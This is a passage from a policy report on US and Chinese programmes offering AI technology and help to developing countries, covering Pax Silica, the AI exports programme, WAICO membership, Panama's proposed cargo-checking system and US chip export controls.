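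There is also less money for AI than the totals suggest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that supports the programme and advised Commerce on it, estimates the two bodies' combined lending capacity at about $305 billion over six years, which has to cover railways, power stations, mines and everything else they finance. The Export-Import Bank's leaders have signalled that its remaining $100 billion could all go to energy and critical minerals. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026, about 13 times what the two lenders could provide in an average year. Credit on this scale is unlikely to change where those companies build, except in a few places where a project is already nearly profitable.

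### Seventy-eight applications and 33 packages

The call closed on 30 June 2026 with 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). According to GPPi, former Commerce officials told Politico that the total was far lower than expected. Both accounts could be true if the department lowered its estimate over time. Either way, the figure is weak evidence of demand, since applicants did not have to name a foreign buyer.

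Commerce designated the first 33 packages on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable implied. It had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after the White House's term "super intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one successful bid. Salesforce, a Californian business software company, will offer its cloud system, data tools and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. It says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

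Small states may get more from the programme's second phase, for which Commerce planned to take applications from 30 November. In this phase, a company can seek help with a single deal without offering all five layers. A ministry that already rents cloud space could then buy just the X-ray software.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica concerns the inputs to AI hardware more than the use of AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of minerals, chips, energy and other things AI needs. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean describes a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement in which the United States adds a separate agreement with each partner. Bean works at ORF America, a Washington think tank, and supports the initiative. He also records complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits.

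The early signatories of the Pax Silica declaration were mostly rich countries. In February 2026, *State Department Launches Edge AI Package Developments* (Quesada, 2026) listed Australia, Greece, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom among them. More joined around a summit in Washington on 25 June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten for the week. Bean puts the total after the summit at 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

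In November, a smaller group went further. The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the protection of technology. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the text does not specify how the governments will carry out these proposals. India is the only one of the ten that the World Bank does not class as high-income.

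The June summit also produced the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 economies signed. In the text that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and plan to cooperate on energy, minerals, skilled workers and chips. They also agreed to explore exporting AI packages jointly to other countries and to widen access to compute, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

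This statement is the closest the American offer comes to help with rules. It gives a small regulator only a general preference for having few of them, whereas an adviser could have helped draft a law. Its signatories merely "express our desire", "aim" and "plan", so a developing state that signed could not hold anyone to the promise of compute.

### The fund and the industrial park

The Pax Silica Fund is the part of the initiative with a budget. Helberg announced in March 2026 that the United States would contribute $250 million to an investment consortium that would include Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) reports his estimate that the consortium would bring together as much as $1 trillion. That figure is the total assets the investors manage, most of which they have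 already invested elsewhere, rather than money they have promised to the fund.

The American contribution would come from the foreign aid budget. Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund* quotes the department's statement that it "intends, working with Congress" to spend the money on mining and processing critical minerals, infrastructure and factories. This might benefit a country with copper or a useful port a good deal, but a country that needs computers for its universities would have to get them elsewhere.

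Lewin said Helberg wanted to start committing the money within a week of the announcement. In November, Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal agencies, examined public records but could not determine how much Congress had approved or how much the department had spent.

The Philippines has received the most concrete proposal of any developing country. Helberg told the Council on Foreign Relations meeting that the two governments had signed a deal to "take possession of 4,000 acres" and explore an industrial park there. Bean expects the park to refine minerals and package chips, with cheaper labour than richer member states have. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the plan as the San Francisco Declaration was signed. The park could bring jobs and exports, but packaging chips for other countries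 does not give Filipino hospitals or schools any AI to use.

### Volunteers, phones and courses

A few smaller programmes suit poorer states better. In New Delhi Kratsios also announced a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the government agency that sends American volunteers abroad. Its technically skilled volunteers will help public services in partner countries use AI. The Peace Corps works in about 60 countries, including some of the poorest, and states can receive volunteers without buying a data centre. One capable engineer could make a real difference in a small health ministry. But volunteers usually go home after about two years, and they will probably teach American products because the Tech Corps is meant to spread American AI.

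The State Department's Edge AI Package would award up to $200 million in aid, through a competition, to speed the spread of secure and affordable smartphones in the Indo-Pacific (Patel, 2026, *Department of State Launches $200 Million Edge AI Package*). At $20 a phone, that would subsidize ten million phones in a region with more than half the world's people. The phones must run Android or Apple's iOS. Most Chinese phone makers use Android too, so this condition alone would exclude few of them apart from Huawei. But a department spokesperson quoted by Quesada called the scheme an alternative to "high-risk vendors", so the maker will presumably matter as well.

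Phones are a sensible choice for countries with little compute, because the smaller open-weight models now run on them. Phones also serve people directly, including those who could not afford to rent capacity in a data centre.

Pax Silica's training program is the Foundry School Initiative, which is preparing AI courses with Stanford University. Bean counts it among Pax Silica's few tangible results and wants it extended to meet demand in the global South. China, by contrast, has pledged a specific number of training places, 5,000.

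### What has arrived

Most of these programmes were still at an early stage in December 2026.

| Programme | What the government announced | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Exports programme | Support for American companies that sell full-stack packages | 33 packages on the menu, with no buyer required |
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million for supply chains | Intention announced in March; spending unclear |
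| Philippine industrial park | 4,000 acres for industry | Land deal signed; protests under way |
| Edge AI Package | Up to $200 million for smartphones | Competition opened in February |
| Tech Corps | Technical volunteers for partner countries | Announced in February |
| Chip exports to Qatar | Tens of billions of dollars' worth | Agreement between governments in November |

The largest deal in the table is with Qatar, a very rich country. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement that allows Qatar to import American chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be 100 times the maximum budget for smartphones. Washington is giving Qatar permission to import the chips, which Qatar will pay for itself.

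American technology reaches developing countries in large amounts, mostly outside these programmes. IFP reports that American companies accounted for more than half of all investment in AI data centres outside the United States as of 2025. People in poor countries use ChatGPT and Gemini on ordinary phones, and developers such as Sunbird AI build on Google's free Gemma models. American help is therefore substantial if it includes everything that American companies supply, but the government's own programmes have so far added little that a poor state could use.

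### Who can buy a package

Many states cannot afford AI chips in large numbers. Ten thousand H100s would cost roughly $300 million, excluding the building and power supply, which is more than a third of Dominica's annual GDP. Electricity can be an obstacle even when foreign investors provide the money. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya that, at full size, would draw power equal to about 40 per cent of the country's peak demand. IFP says the project has reportedly stalled and treats it as a warning against building more than local customers need.

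IFP warned Commerce that packages on the scale of a data centre would exclude many developing countries, and proposed smaller ones. It also preferred cloud services run by American companies, because customers can start at once and pay only for what they use, which a state without $300 million could afford. But IFP also counts "stickiness" as an advantage, meaning that customers come to depend on the service and Chinese competitors find it harder to enter the market. The American provider can also cut off access.

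The programme's selection rules favour countries where the two powers compete. A consortium has a stronger case if its target market has proven demand and if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. GPPi expects much of the effort to go to large markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where Chinese companies are already strong. IFP recommends Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. The rules give Washington little reason to help a country that has few customers and attracts no Chinese interest. Chad and Malawi could therefore get less American attention than Kenya partly because China is less interested in them.

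Staffing will narrow the choice further. The International Trade Administration, whose officers promote American exports, works in 80 markets, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). That is fewer than half of the world's countries. IANS reported that officials worried about staff shortages at Commerce and State. IFP notes that the American agreement with the United Arab Emirates took a year of high-level talks, and the government cannot repeat that effort in dozens of countries.

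### The case for selling

American officials argue that developing countries need AI quickly and that companies can supply it faster than aid agencies. Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that these countries were "falling behind" at a critical moment, and urged them to adopt AI in health care, education, farming and government services. In his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to shift the discussion from safety to opportunity.

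They also say that the American product is better and safer to rely on. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls the United States the leader in "trusted" systems. Even GPPi, which is critical of the programme, describes the American packages as "admittedly superior", though it adds that Chinese open-weight models are cheaper to run. A government that worries about Chinese access to its data has good reason to prefer an American supplier, but it would still depend on a foreign power. In 2026 Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them. A hospital abroad that relied on one of those models could have lost access to it.

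Lewin and Helberg base most of their case on private capital. Lewin said that aid budgets are "tiny, tiny" beside what American companies can invest, and that no country has become rich through aid. Helberg added that the governments he visits ask for American technology companies and training for their young people, never for more non-profits. Lewin also responded to the charge that this approach is transactional. He said that all diplomacy is transactional, and that projects that visibly serve American interests will last longer because taxpayers will support them.

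This last point has some merit, given how quickly USAID's programmes disappeared. The argument about capital is weaker. Afsaneh Beschloss, the investor who chaired the meeting, pointed out that South Korea had used aid to become self-supporting. She also said that returns in emerging markets had been far lower than in the United States, so even international investors sent their money to America. Helberg replied that few places have produced a Silicon Valley, and Lewin said that poor countries should reduce corruption and lift restrictions on investors. Both may be right, but neither reply is a reason for an investor to put money into a poor country now. America's large capital markets do little for Malawi if almost none of the money goes there.

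### Is it capacity building?

Some critics doubt that the exports programme will change much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Salesforce, for example, already has government customers in more than 30 countries. The selection process may make this more likely, since Commerce uses no fixed scoring and will designate any proposal it judges to be in the national interest. GPPi fears that this leaves room for cronyism.

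A more basic objection is that the United States is selling products and calling it help. A product that is sold can still help, as when a clinic buys a diagnostic tool that lets it treat more patients. Huawei's data centre in Kenya was also a sale, with a loan attached. But a customer's ability to do things for itself depends largely on training, and the American call for proposals lists "workforce-training or capacity-building components" as optional, so a consortium can be selected without offering them.

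What the government measures will also affect what companies provide. The US Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies abroad, reports that each dollar it spent in 2024 produced $231 in American exports. IFP proposes that Commerce also track how soon new data centres start operating, how much customers use them and how many renew their cloud contracts. Those would be better measures than the value of signed deals, but a country could do well on all of them even if none of its officials understood how its data centres worked.

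## Can a state accept both offers?

No treaty forbids a state from taking AI help from both powers, and many already do. Chan and Tang (2026) report in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, an Associated Press article, that the research lab AidData has found Chinese official grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. People in most of those countries presumably use American software as well. Joining both powers' organisations is harder, because Washington now wants its partners to choose between them.

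### The American demand

Washington did not at first ask its partners to choose between American and Chinese offers. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for partners that also worked with China, because anyone who set one "would quickly run out of friends" (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). According to a commentary in Caixin Global, the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that membership did not require it to choose.

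On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter with the opposite message. The letter was for the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, who include Pax Silica's members and some looser supporters. According to the Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and that no state could combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that a country joining Beijing's framework would lose its place in the American coalition.

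It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. Reuters had seen only an undated draft, and the department declined to discuss it. According to the Caixin commentary, Singapore received the letter in August, but Reuters' reporting does not confirm this.

In October the department made much the same demand in public, telling Chan and Tang that a country loses its claim to be a trusted partner if it is "substantively engaging" in projects that promote a rival vision of AI. This wording is vaguer than the draft's, which concerned membership. A state might engage substantively with WAICO as an observer. Or it might join, do almost nothing, and argue that its engagement was not substantive. Using Chinese models apparently does not count, since a Kyoto professor told Chan and Tang that Japan, one of Pax Silica's earliest signatories, is not expected to reject them for low-risk purposes.

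The threat is also fairly narrow. A state that leaves Pax Silica loses access to shared investment projects and a seat in some meetings. The quoted parts of the draft and the October statement contain no threat to withhold chips. But the Commerce Department has wide discretion over export licences, so a government that has just annoyed Washington could reasonably expect its suppliers to wait longer for them.

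American officials have a reasonable argument for exclusivity. Pax Silica's members are supposed to coordinate export controls and protect sensitive technology, and it would be awkward to plan controls on China with a government that also sits on the Council of a Chinese-led organisation. The argument is weaker for a country that mainly supplies copper. The China analyst Rui Ma, quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, thought the letter could do Washington more harm than good, because other countries would see the United States restricting access while China promoted openness.

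### China's open door

China has made no such demand. Any willing government may join WAICO, and the Chinese embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that AI "should not be owned by major countries". In Qi and Yin (2026), *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times contrasted this openness with American coercion. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Chan and Tang that Beijing has to court third countries because it is still building a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies.

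Chinese help still comes with conditions, most of them outside the WAICO agreement. The best established concerns Taiwan. China gives little or no official aid to the dozen or so states that recognise Taiwan's government. It also writes this condition into some loan contracts. In the sample that Gelpern and colleagues studied, the China Development Bank could call a default if the borrower broke off diplomatic relations with China.

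Other conditions become clear only when a state breaks them. In December 2021, weeks after Taiwan opened an office in Lithuania under its own name, Lithuanian exporters found that Chinese customs had stopped clearing their goods. China denied that it had imposed any sanctions. A government that relies on Chinese equipment is not told which acts would bring such a response, so it may avoid some that Beijing would not punish.

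Influence can also work without threats. Milev (2026), in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, argues that Waico needs no formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. One way would be to spread Chinese standards to small regulators.

China could also become less open. Reuters reported that in the summer of 2026 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

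### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in accepting both offers. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, brought the country into Pax Silica in Washington in June 2026 and went to Shanghai three weeks later to sign the WAICO agreement. In August, Reuters reported that it knew of no other country belonging to both, and that the double membership had alarmed officials in Washington.

Kazakhstan hopes to get factories, technical partnerships and, above all, computing power from the American side. Earlier in the year its government signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley" that would use the country's cheap electricity. China gives it a founding member's vote in WAICO and a great deal of ordinary investment. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The two figures are not comparable, because the first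 is the maximum for one project over several years and the second is one year's investment across all industries.

Kazakhstan could most easily lose the data centres, because they need chips that Washington can withhold. Breaking with China would probably hurt more people, because the countries share a long border and China is one of Kazakhstan's two largest trading partners. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, told Chan and Tang that her country was in a "very precarious spot" and did not want a binary choice.

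Yet Washington had not carried out its threat by late October, when Kazakhstan still belonged to both. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither was the Philippines, which belongs only to Pax Silica and has the most concrete project of any developing member. Kazakhstan's minerals probably protect it, because the United States wants sources outside China and expelling a supplier would defeat much of Pax Silica's purpose.

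### Indonesia and Vietnam

Indonesia was one of WAICO's five South-East Asian founders, along with Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar (Starr 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). It has not joined Pax Silica. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said Indonesia should be able to belong to both and "choose the best system".

Indonesia is getting American technology anyway. According to Wong and colleagues, a 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam will run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027. The Australian firm Firmus will operate it. The campus's co-developer is DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese data centre firm GDS. Indonesia provides the land and electricity, so it will gain rent, taxes and some jobs, but its ministries and universities may not get any of the computing power.

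By September 2026, Indonesia had therefore not lost its American chips over its WAICO membership. Washington also has reason to court Indonesia, which GPPi expects the exports programme to target and the Institute for Progress recommends as a target. In a quarrel with Washington, the country could lose mostly chips not yet delivered and campuses not yet built. Its ties to China are older and go well beyond AI. The Washington research group C4ADS estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies control about three quarters of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity.

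Vietnam joined WAICO on 31 July, two weeks after the founders. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, describes Vietnam's foreign policy as "bamboo diplomacy", firm on core interests and flexible in tactics, which lets it avoid taking sides between great powers. In September Vietnam's deputy science minister, Hoang Minh, proposed three areas of AI cooperation between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) (*Việt Nam proposes three areas of AI cooperation between ASEAN and China*, Việt Nam News, 2026). The American company Nvidia agreed with Vietnam's government in December 2024 to open an AI research centre in the country. Vietnam also spreads its risks in energy, and in March 2026 it signed an agreement with Russia for two nuclear reactors.

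For Vietnam, trade matters far more than any AI programme. In 2024 the United States bought nearly 30 per cent of Vietnam's exports, while China supplied more than a third of its imports, including many of the parts in the goods Vietnam sells to Americans. Without mentioning chips, Washington could press Vietnam over AI by threatening tariffs, and Beijing could do so by delaying parts at the border.

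### Singapore

Singapore was an early member of Pax Silica, and China has invited it to join WAICO. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, told parliament in September that the government would weigh the invitation alongside its wider relations with China and other partners, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). The government was still considering the invitation in late October.

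Singapore is rich and does not need WAICO's training courses. Teo's main concern was interoperability, because Singaporean companies would struggle if China and the West adopted incompatible standards. 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese article, quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian as saying that membership would give Singapore more say over standards if WAICO worked independently. Another scholar, Miguel Alberto Gomez, thought membership could also give Singapore technology it cannot develop at home and reduce its reliance on the United States.

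Analysts in the same article warned that the United States could impose technology sanctions if Singapore joined. That would be a severe response to a close security partner, and Washington has not publicly threatened it. But Singapore's economy depends on American investment and chips, and Anthropic is setting up its latest Asian office there. Singapore can also get much of what China offers without joining anything, and AI Singapore already builds on Qwen.

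ASEAN has no common position on either organisation, so its members cannot cite one to defend their choices. By the end of July, seven of its eleven members (the five founders, Vietnam and Brunei) had signed the WAICO agreement. Two of those seven, Singapore and the Philippines, were the only ASEAN members that belonged to Pax Silica.

### What can be combined

These cases suggest that technology is easier to combine than membership, though it depends on which technology.

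| Combination | Can a state have both? |
|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models on American chips | Yes |
| WAICO membership and American chips | Yes so far, as in Indonesia |
| WAICO membership and Pax Silica membership | Washington says no, but Kazakhstan had both in October 2026 |
| A Chinese model in a subsidised American package | No, under the exports programme's rules |
| Huawei AI chips and licensed American chips | Risky, because Washington may refuse or delay licences |
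| Licensed American chips and large Chinese tenants | Only with Washington's permission |

Models and chips from rival countries work together easily. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed AI company Humain has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, and in September 2026 it unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model. In 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a model based on the Chinese model Qwen that ran on chips from the American firm Cerebras.

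The Caixin commentary explains why governments can split the hardware market but not the market for open models. Few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so officials can count and stop shipments. Anyone can copy the files of an open-weight model, so a ban would require policing every developer who might have a copy.

Control of chips gives some control over models, because a state that cannot buy good chips can download the largest Chinese models but cannot do much with them. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (2026) describes Chinese open models as free, powerful and able to run on existing equipment, without an American licence. That is true of small models. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a ministry would need at least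 13 just to load the model, and more to serve many users.

Chinese hardware causes more trouble than Chinese software. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, saying Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. Malaysia made its short-lived Ascend announcement within a week of that warning. Officials may have had several reasons to back out, but the plan would have put Malaysia's supply of Nvidia chips at risk.

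G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Washington and Microsoft were willing to reward the company for giving up Chinese equipment, and K2 Think suggests they did not object to a Chinese model afterwards.

American chip controls now also affect data centres' customers. In August, The Next Web reported that the Commerce Department was examining how Chinese companies rent time on Nvidia chips they cannot buy. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre owner in Indonesia or Malaysia might therefore have to turn away Chinese customers to keep receiving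 American chips. For a country that hoped to earn money from both powers, losing those customers could matter more than the draft letter.

### India and the Gulf states

States can also turn to suppliers other than the United States and China. Dhanani (2026) writes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India and the Gulf states, along with China, are giving developing countries more choice and making it harder for the United States to lead.

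India has the more relevant experience for a poor country. It has run short courses for foreign officials since 1964, and an institute in Bangalore developed MOSIP, an open-source system for national identity records that countries including the Philippines and Ethiopia have adopted. Neither is an AI programme, but both show that India can provide cheap public technology that other governments then run themselves. In *South-South AI Collaboration*, Sharma and Munga (2026) saw the AI summit in New Delhi that February as a chance to test and formalise new forms of such cooperation.

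At the G20 summit in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, four times the American contribution to the Pax Silica Fund. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to run AI services for customers across Asia and Africa from their own data centres. A ministry in Nairobi, for example, could then rent computing power from Abu Dhabi.

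Accepting help from the Gulf or India would add a supplier without removing the dependence on Washington. The Gulf's large data centres run on American chips, whose licences can restrict who uses them, and the Middle East Institute itself presents the plan as a "U.S.-aligned" model. India also imports its most advanced AI chips, belongs to Pax Silica and has stayed out of WAICO. Neither would give much independence to a government that mainly fears an American cut-off. They would be more useful to a government that wants better prices or a donor that speaks for developing countries.

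Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, draws on India and the Emirates to argue that most nations cannot be fully self-sufficient in AI but need not depend on the United States or China. These examples are encouraging for Brazil or Indonesia, but less so for Malawi, which lacks both India's engineers and the Emirates' money.

### Are two suppliers safer than one?

Wong and colleagues think South-East Asian states should resist the American demand. They cite the order of June 2026, since lifted, that limited Anthropic's most advanced models to American nationals. A hospital running a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers could have kept working, though perhaps with a weaker system. A second supplier also gives a government bargaining power when it renews a contract.

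This protection depends on whether one supplier can replace the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that each power has a 5 per cent chance of cutting a country off in a given year, and that the two decide independently. If either supplier could run the hospital's system alone, the hospital would lose service only if both cut it off, a chance of 0.25 per cent. If the system needed both American chips and a Chinese maintenance contract, losing either would stop it, and the chance would be 9.75 per cent, almost twice the 5 per cent risk of relying on one power for both.

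Many states that take help from both are closer to the riskier case, because they get data centres and loans from one power and chips from the other, and cannot quickly replace either. The two powers' decisions are also linked. A crisis over Taiwan, for example, could lead both to demand loyalty in the same week.

Keeping real substitutes is expensive because a government would have to pay for spare capacity and train staff on both systems. Many countries cannot staff even one. Malaysia, one of the region's more advanced economies, needs 50,000 engineers but produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year, according to Wong and colleagues. They conclude that for Cambodia and Laos, building basic skills matters far more than hedging.

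Bargaining power is just as uneven. Kyle Chan calls the countries that both powers want "swing countries". Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity, and Indonesia has nickel, land and nearly 300 million people. Such states can ask each power to improve on the other's terms, and either power would lose something by punishing them. Lesotho can sign the same agreements, but Washington and Beijing would lose little by withdrawing from them.

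Having two suppliers therefore protects a state's independence mainly when the state has something both powers want and could keep its essential services running if it lost one supplier. Few developing states meet both conditions. The rest can still reduce their risk cheaply by keeping copies of open-weight models small enough to run on machines they already own, and by storing their data in a form that another supplier's software can read. If either power cut off a ministry, it could still use these models, though they would not replace a data centre.

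## Does either offer help a state check AI activity on its territory?

Neither offer includes help with inspecting data centres. The closest American programme is a customs project in Panama. The conditions attached to American chips reveal a good deal about who uses them, but mostly to Washington rather than the host state. China has proposed ways of testing AI models and sharing the results, but these do not cover hardware.

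### A cargo-checking system for Panama

Panama joined Pax Silica in June 2026, according to Panamá América's *Panamá oficializa su adhesión a Pax Silica* (2026). IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported that American officials at the summit in Washington that week announced $50 million in aid and a "Pax Pass" platform for moving valuable AI goods. Over the summer, the State Department invited bids for a cargo-checking system in Panama that it calls the Silicon Highway, which is probably the same project as Pax Pass.

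The U.S. Department of State's funding notice, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, offers up to $50 million in total to one to three American organisations, if the money is available. They would normally have two years to do the work, starting with Panama's customs and ports and then extending the system to other partners. That maximum is a fifth of what the Department announced for the whole Pax Silica Fund.

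Suppose a smuggler wants to send two AI servers, holding 16 H100 chips, through Panama labelled as office computers. The system would first combine the filings that importers and carriers must make before cargo arrives with optional documents such as invoices. The notice lists these filings under their American customs names, so the builder would have to match them to Panama's own forms.

AI software would then compare the documents and score the shipment for anomalies. The smuggler can forge an invoice, but the airline's manifest might name a different buyer, or the sender might never have shipped office computers before. The results would go to customs, tax and port authorities.

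A second stage would add X-ray images and detailed photographs. The software would check these for goods that do not match their description, unusual densities and wrong quantities. AI servers contain large metal heat sinks, so they should look quite different from desktop computers on an X-ray.

Shippers whose goods pass these checks could earn a place on a registry of trusted shippers, and customs would clear their cargo faster, in a "Fast Lane". The system would also log everyone who handles the cargo between the freight depot and the port of destination. Each person who adds an entry signs it with a secret digital key, and if somebody alters the entry later, the signature no longer matches. The signature cannot show that the entry was true, however, because a bribed clerk at the depot could sign a false one.

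False alarms could be a bigger problem than forgery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million shipments pass through in a year and 100 of them hide AI chips. If the software catches 90 of those but also flags 1 per cent of the honest shipments, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Customs officers would have to open about 28 shipments a day, and would find chips in about one of every 112 they opened. That would be a lot of work for a small customs service, but it would be possible, unlike searching all million shipments.

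The system could help a national authority build its register of chips. Importers have to file papers for Huawei and Nvidia servers alike, so in principle customs could see both. One of the project's stated aims is to follow goods as far as "end-use deployment", but the three pieces of work the notice describes cover only customs and shipping. Once the servers reach a data centre, the owner could resell them or train a forbidden model on them without the system recording it. The notice also doesn't require chip serial numbers, which an authority would need to tell one server from another years later.

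### Who would control the system

The State Department would choose the builder, and only American companies, non-profit organisations and universities may apply. A panel of American officials and experts scores the bids, and the under secretary for economic affairs makes the final decision. The Department must then approve each stage of work before the next one begins, as well as every foreign participant, every subcontractor and the key staff. The notice gives Panama no formal vote on any of this, although the project could hardly go ahead without its customs service.

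In *Questions and Answers* (2026), the U.S. Department of State told applicants that it would choose the countries that come after Panama and would not consider letters of interest from local businesses. In a final set of answers, the U.S. Department of State (2026) said it expected to choose those countries about a year into the project. It also said that applicants did not need to work in Spanish, even though Panamanian customs officers will use the system every day. Experience in the region does count towards an applicant's score.

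The candidates are on a list of 21 countries and economies. Most are rich, but the list includes Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which all signed the WAICO agreement that July. It includes no African countries. When an applicant asked about Nigeria, the Department replied that it would fund activities only in listed places.

Panama would still gain some capacity of its own, because the builder must connect the system to the software that customs and ports already use and train officials to run it independently. This project requires customs training, which is optional in the American exports programme. Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026) adds that Panama's customs officers would keep their legal responsibilities, so a high anomaly score would not by itself stop a shipment. Close supervision is also normal for this kind of American grant, and a donor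 has good reason to watch how a contractor spends $50 million.

Ownership could matter for longer than supervision. The Department reserves its rights to use what the project creates, under a federal regulation that applies to most American grants. That regulation normally leaves ownership of new software with the grant recipient and lets the American government use it for federal purposes without paying. Panama would own nothing under this rule and would have to negotiate for whatever it wanted to keep. The Department wants money from elsewhere to sustain the system after the pilot, so Panama or the shippers may end up paying an American company to run it.

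### Who would see Panama's cargo data

The notice names customs, tax and port authorities as the system's users. It neither gives the State Department access to individual cargo records nor rules this out. The builder would have to keep a real-time count of shipments screened, cleared and flagged, and would send the Department quarterly reports.

The federal regulation on grants adds some uncertainty because it also lets the American government obtain data "produced under" a grant. The system's anomaly scores might well count as such data, though a shipping company's original manifest probably would not. Panama's lawyers could settle the matter by insisting on a clause in the final agreement. They would be wise to do so, because a complete record of AI hardware passing through the country would interest American export control officials.

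The company that runs the system could also have interests of its own. One applicant asked what would happen if the builder owned a freight business whose shipments the system would score. The State Department answered that applicants must disclose such interests, and that it would address any safeguards in the award terms. That answer leaves open whether an outsider would audit the scores. Bureaucracy Times found no complete public rules on how a shipper could correct or appeal a mistake.

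Panama already had a private system that does some of the same work. The American company BigBear.ai and Panama's Narval Group announced it in August 2025, and a local shipping group had agreed to use it by May 2026. The State Department did not say it preferred this system, and Bureaucracy Times found no evidence that the companies had applied for the money.

Nobody has publicly confirmed an award. The notice listed an expected start date of 30 September 2026, but as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not verify that the Department had chosen a builder, committed any money or begun work. The official listing gave the project's expected funding as $0, which may be a clerical error. The Department could have made an award without announcing it, but customs officers have not yet received anything to use from the Silicon Highway.

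### The checks that come with American chips

American export controls already provide some of the information a treaty would need. They apply to chips that countries have bought in large numbers, so they matter more in practice than the Panama project.

A company needs a licence to export advanced chips to many countries. It must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. The licence can specify who may use the chips, where and on what conditions. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the exporter has also needed a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in China, even when the buyer is located elsewhere. The rule therefore covers sales to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company.

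Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The chance to do so arose after the US government stopped enforcing the Biden administration's wider rule on AI chips in May 2025, and some companies apparently concluded that the older licence requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that the older requirement still applied. The guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to shut down if they were otherwise following the rules.

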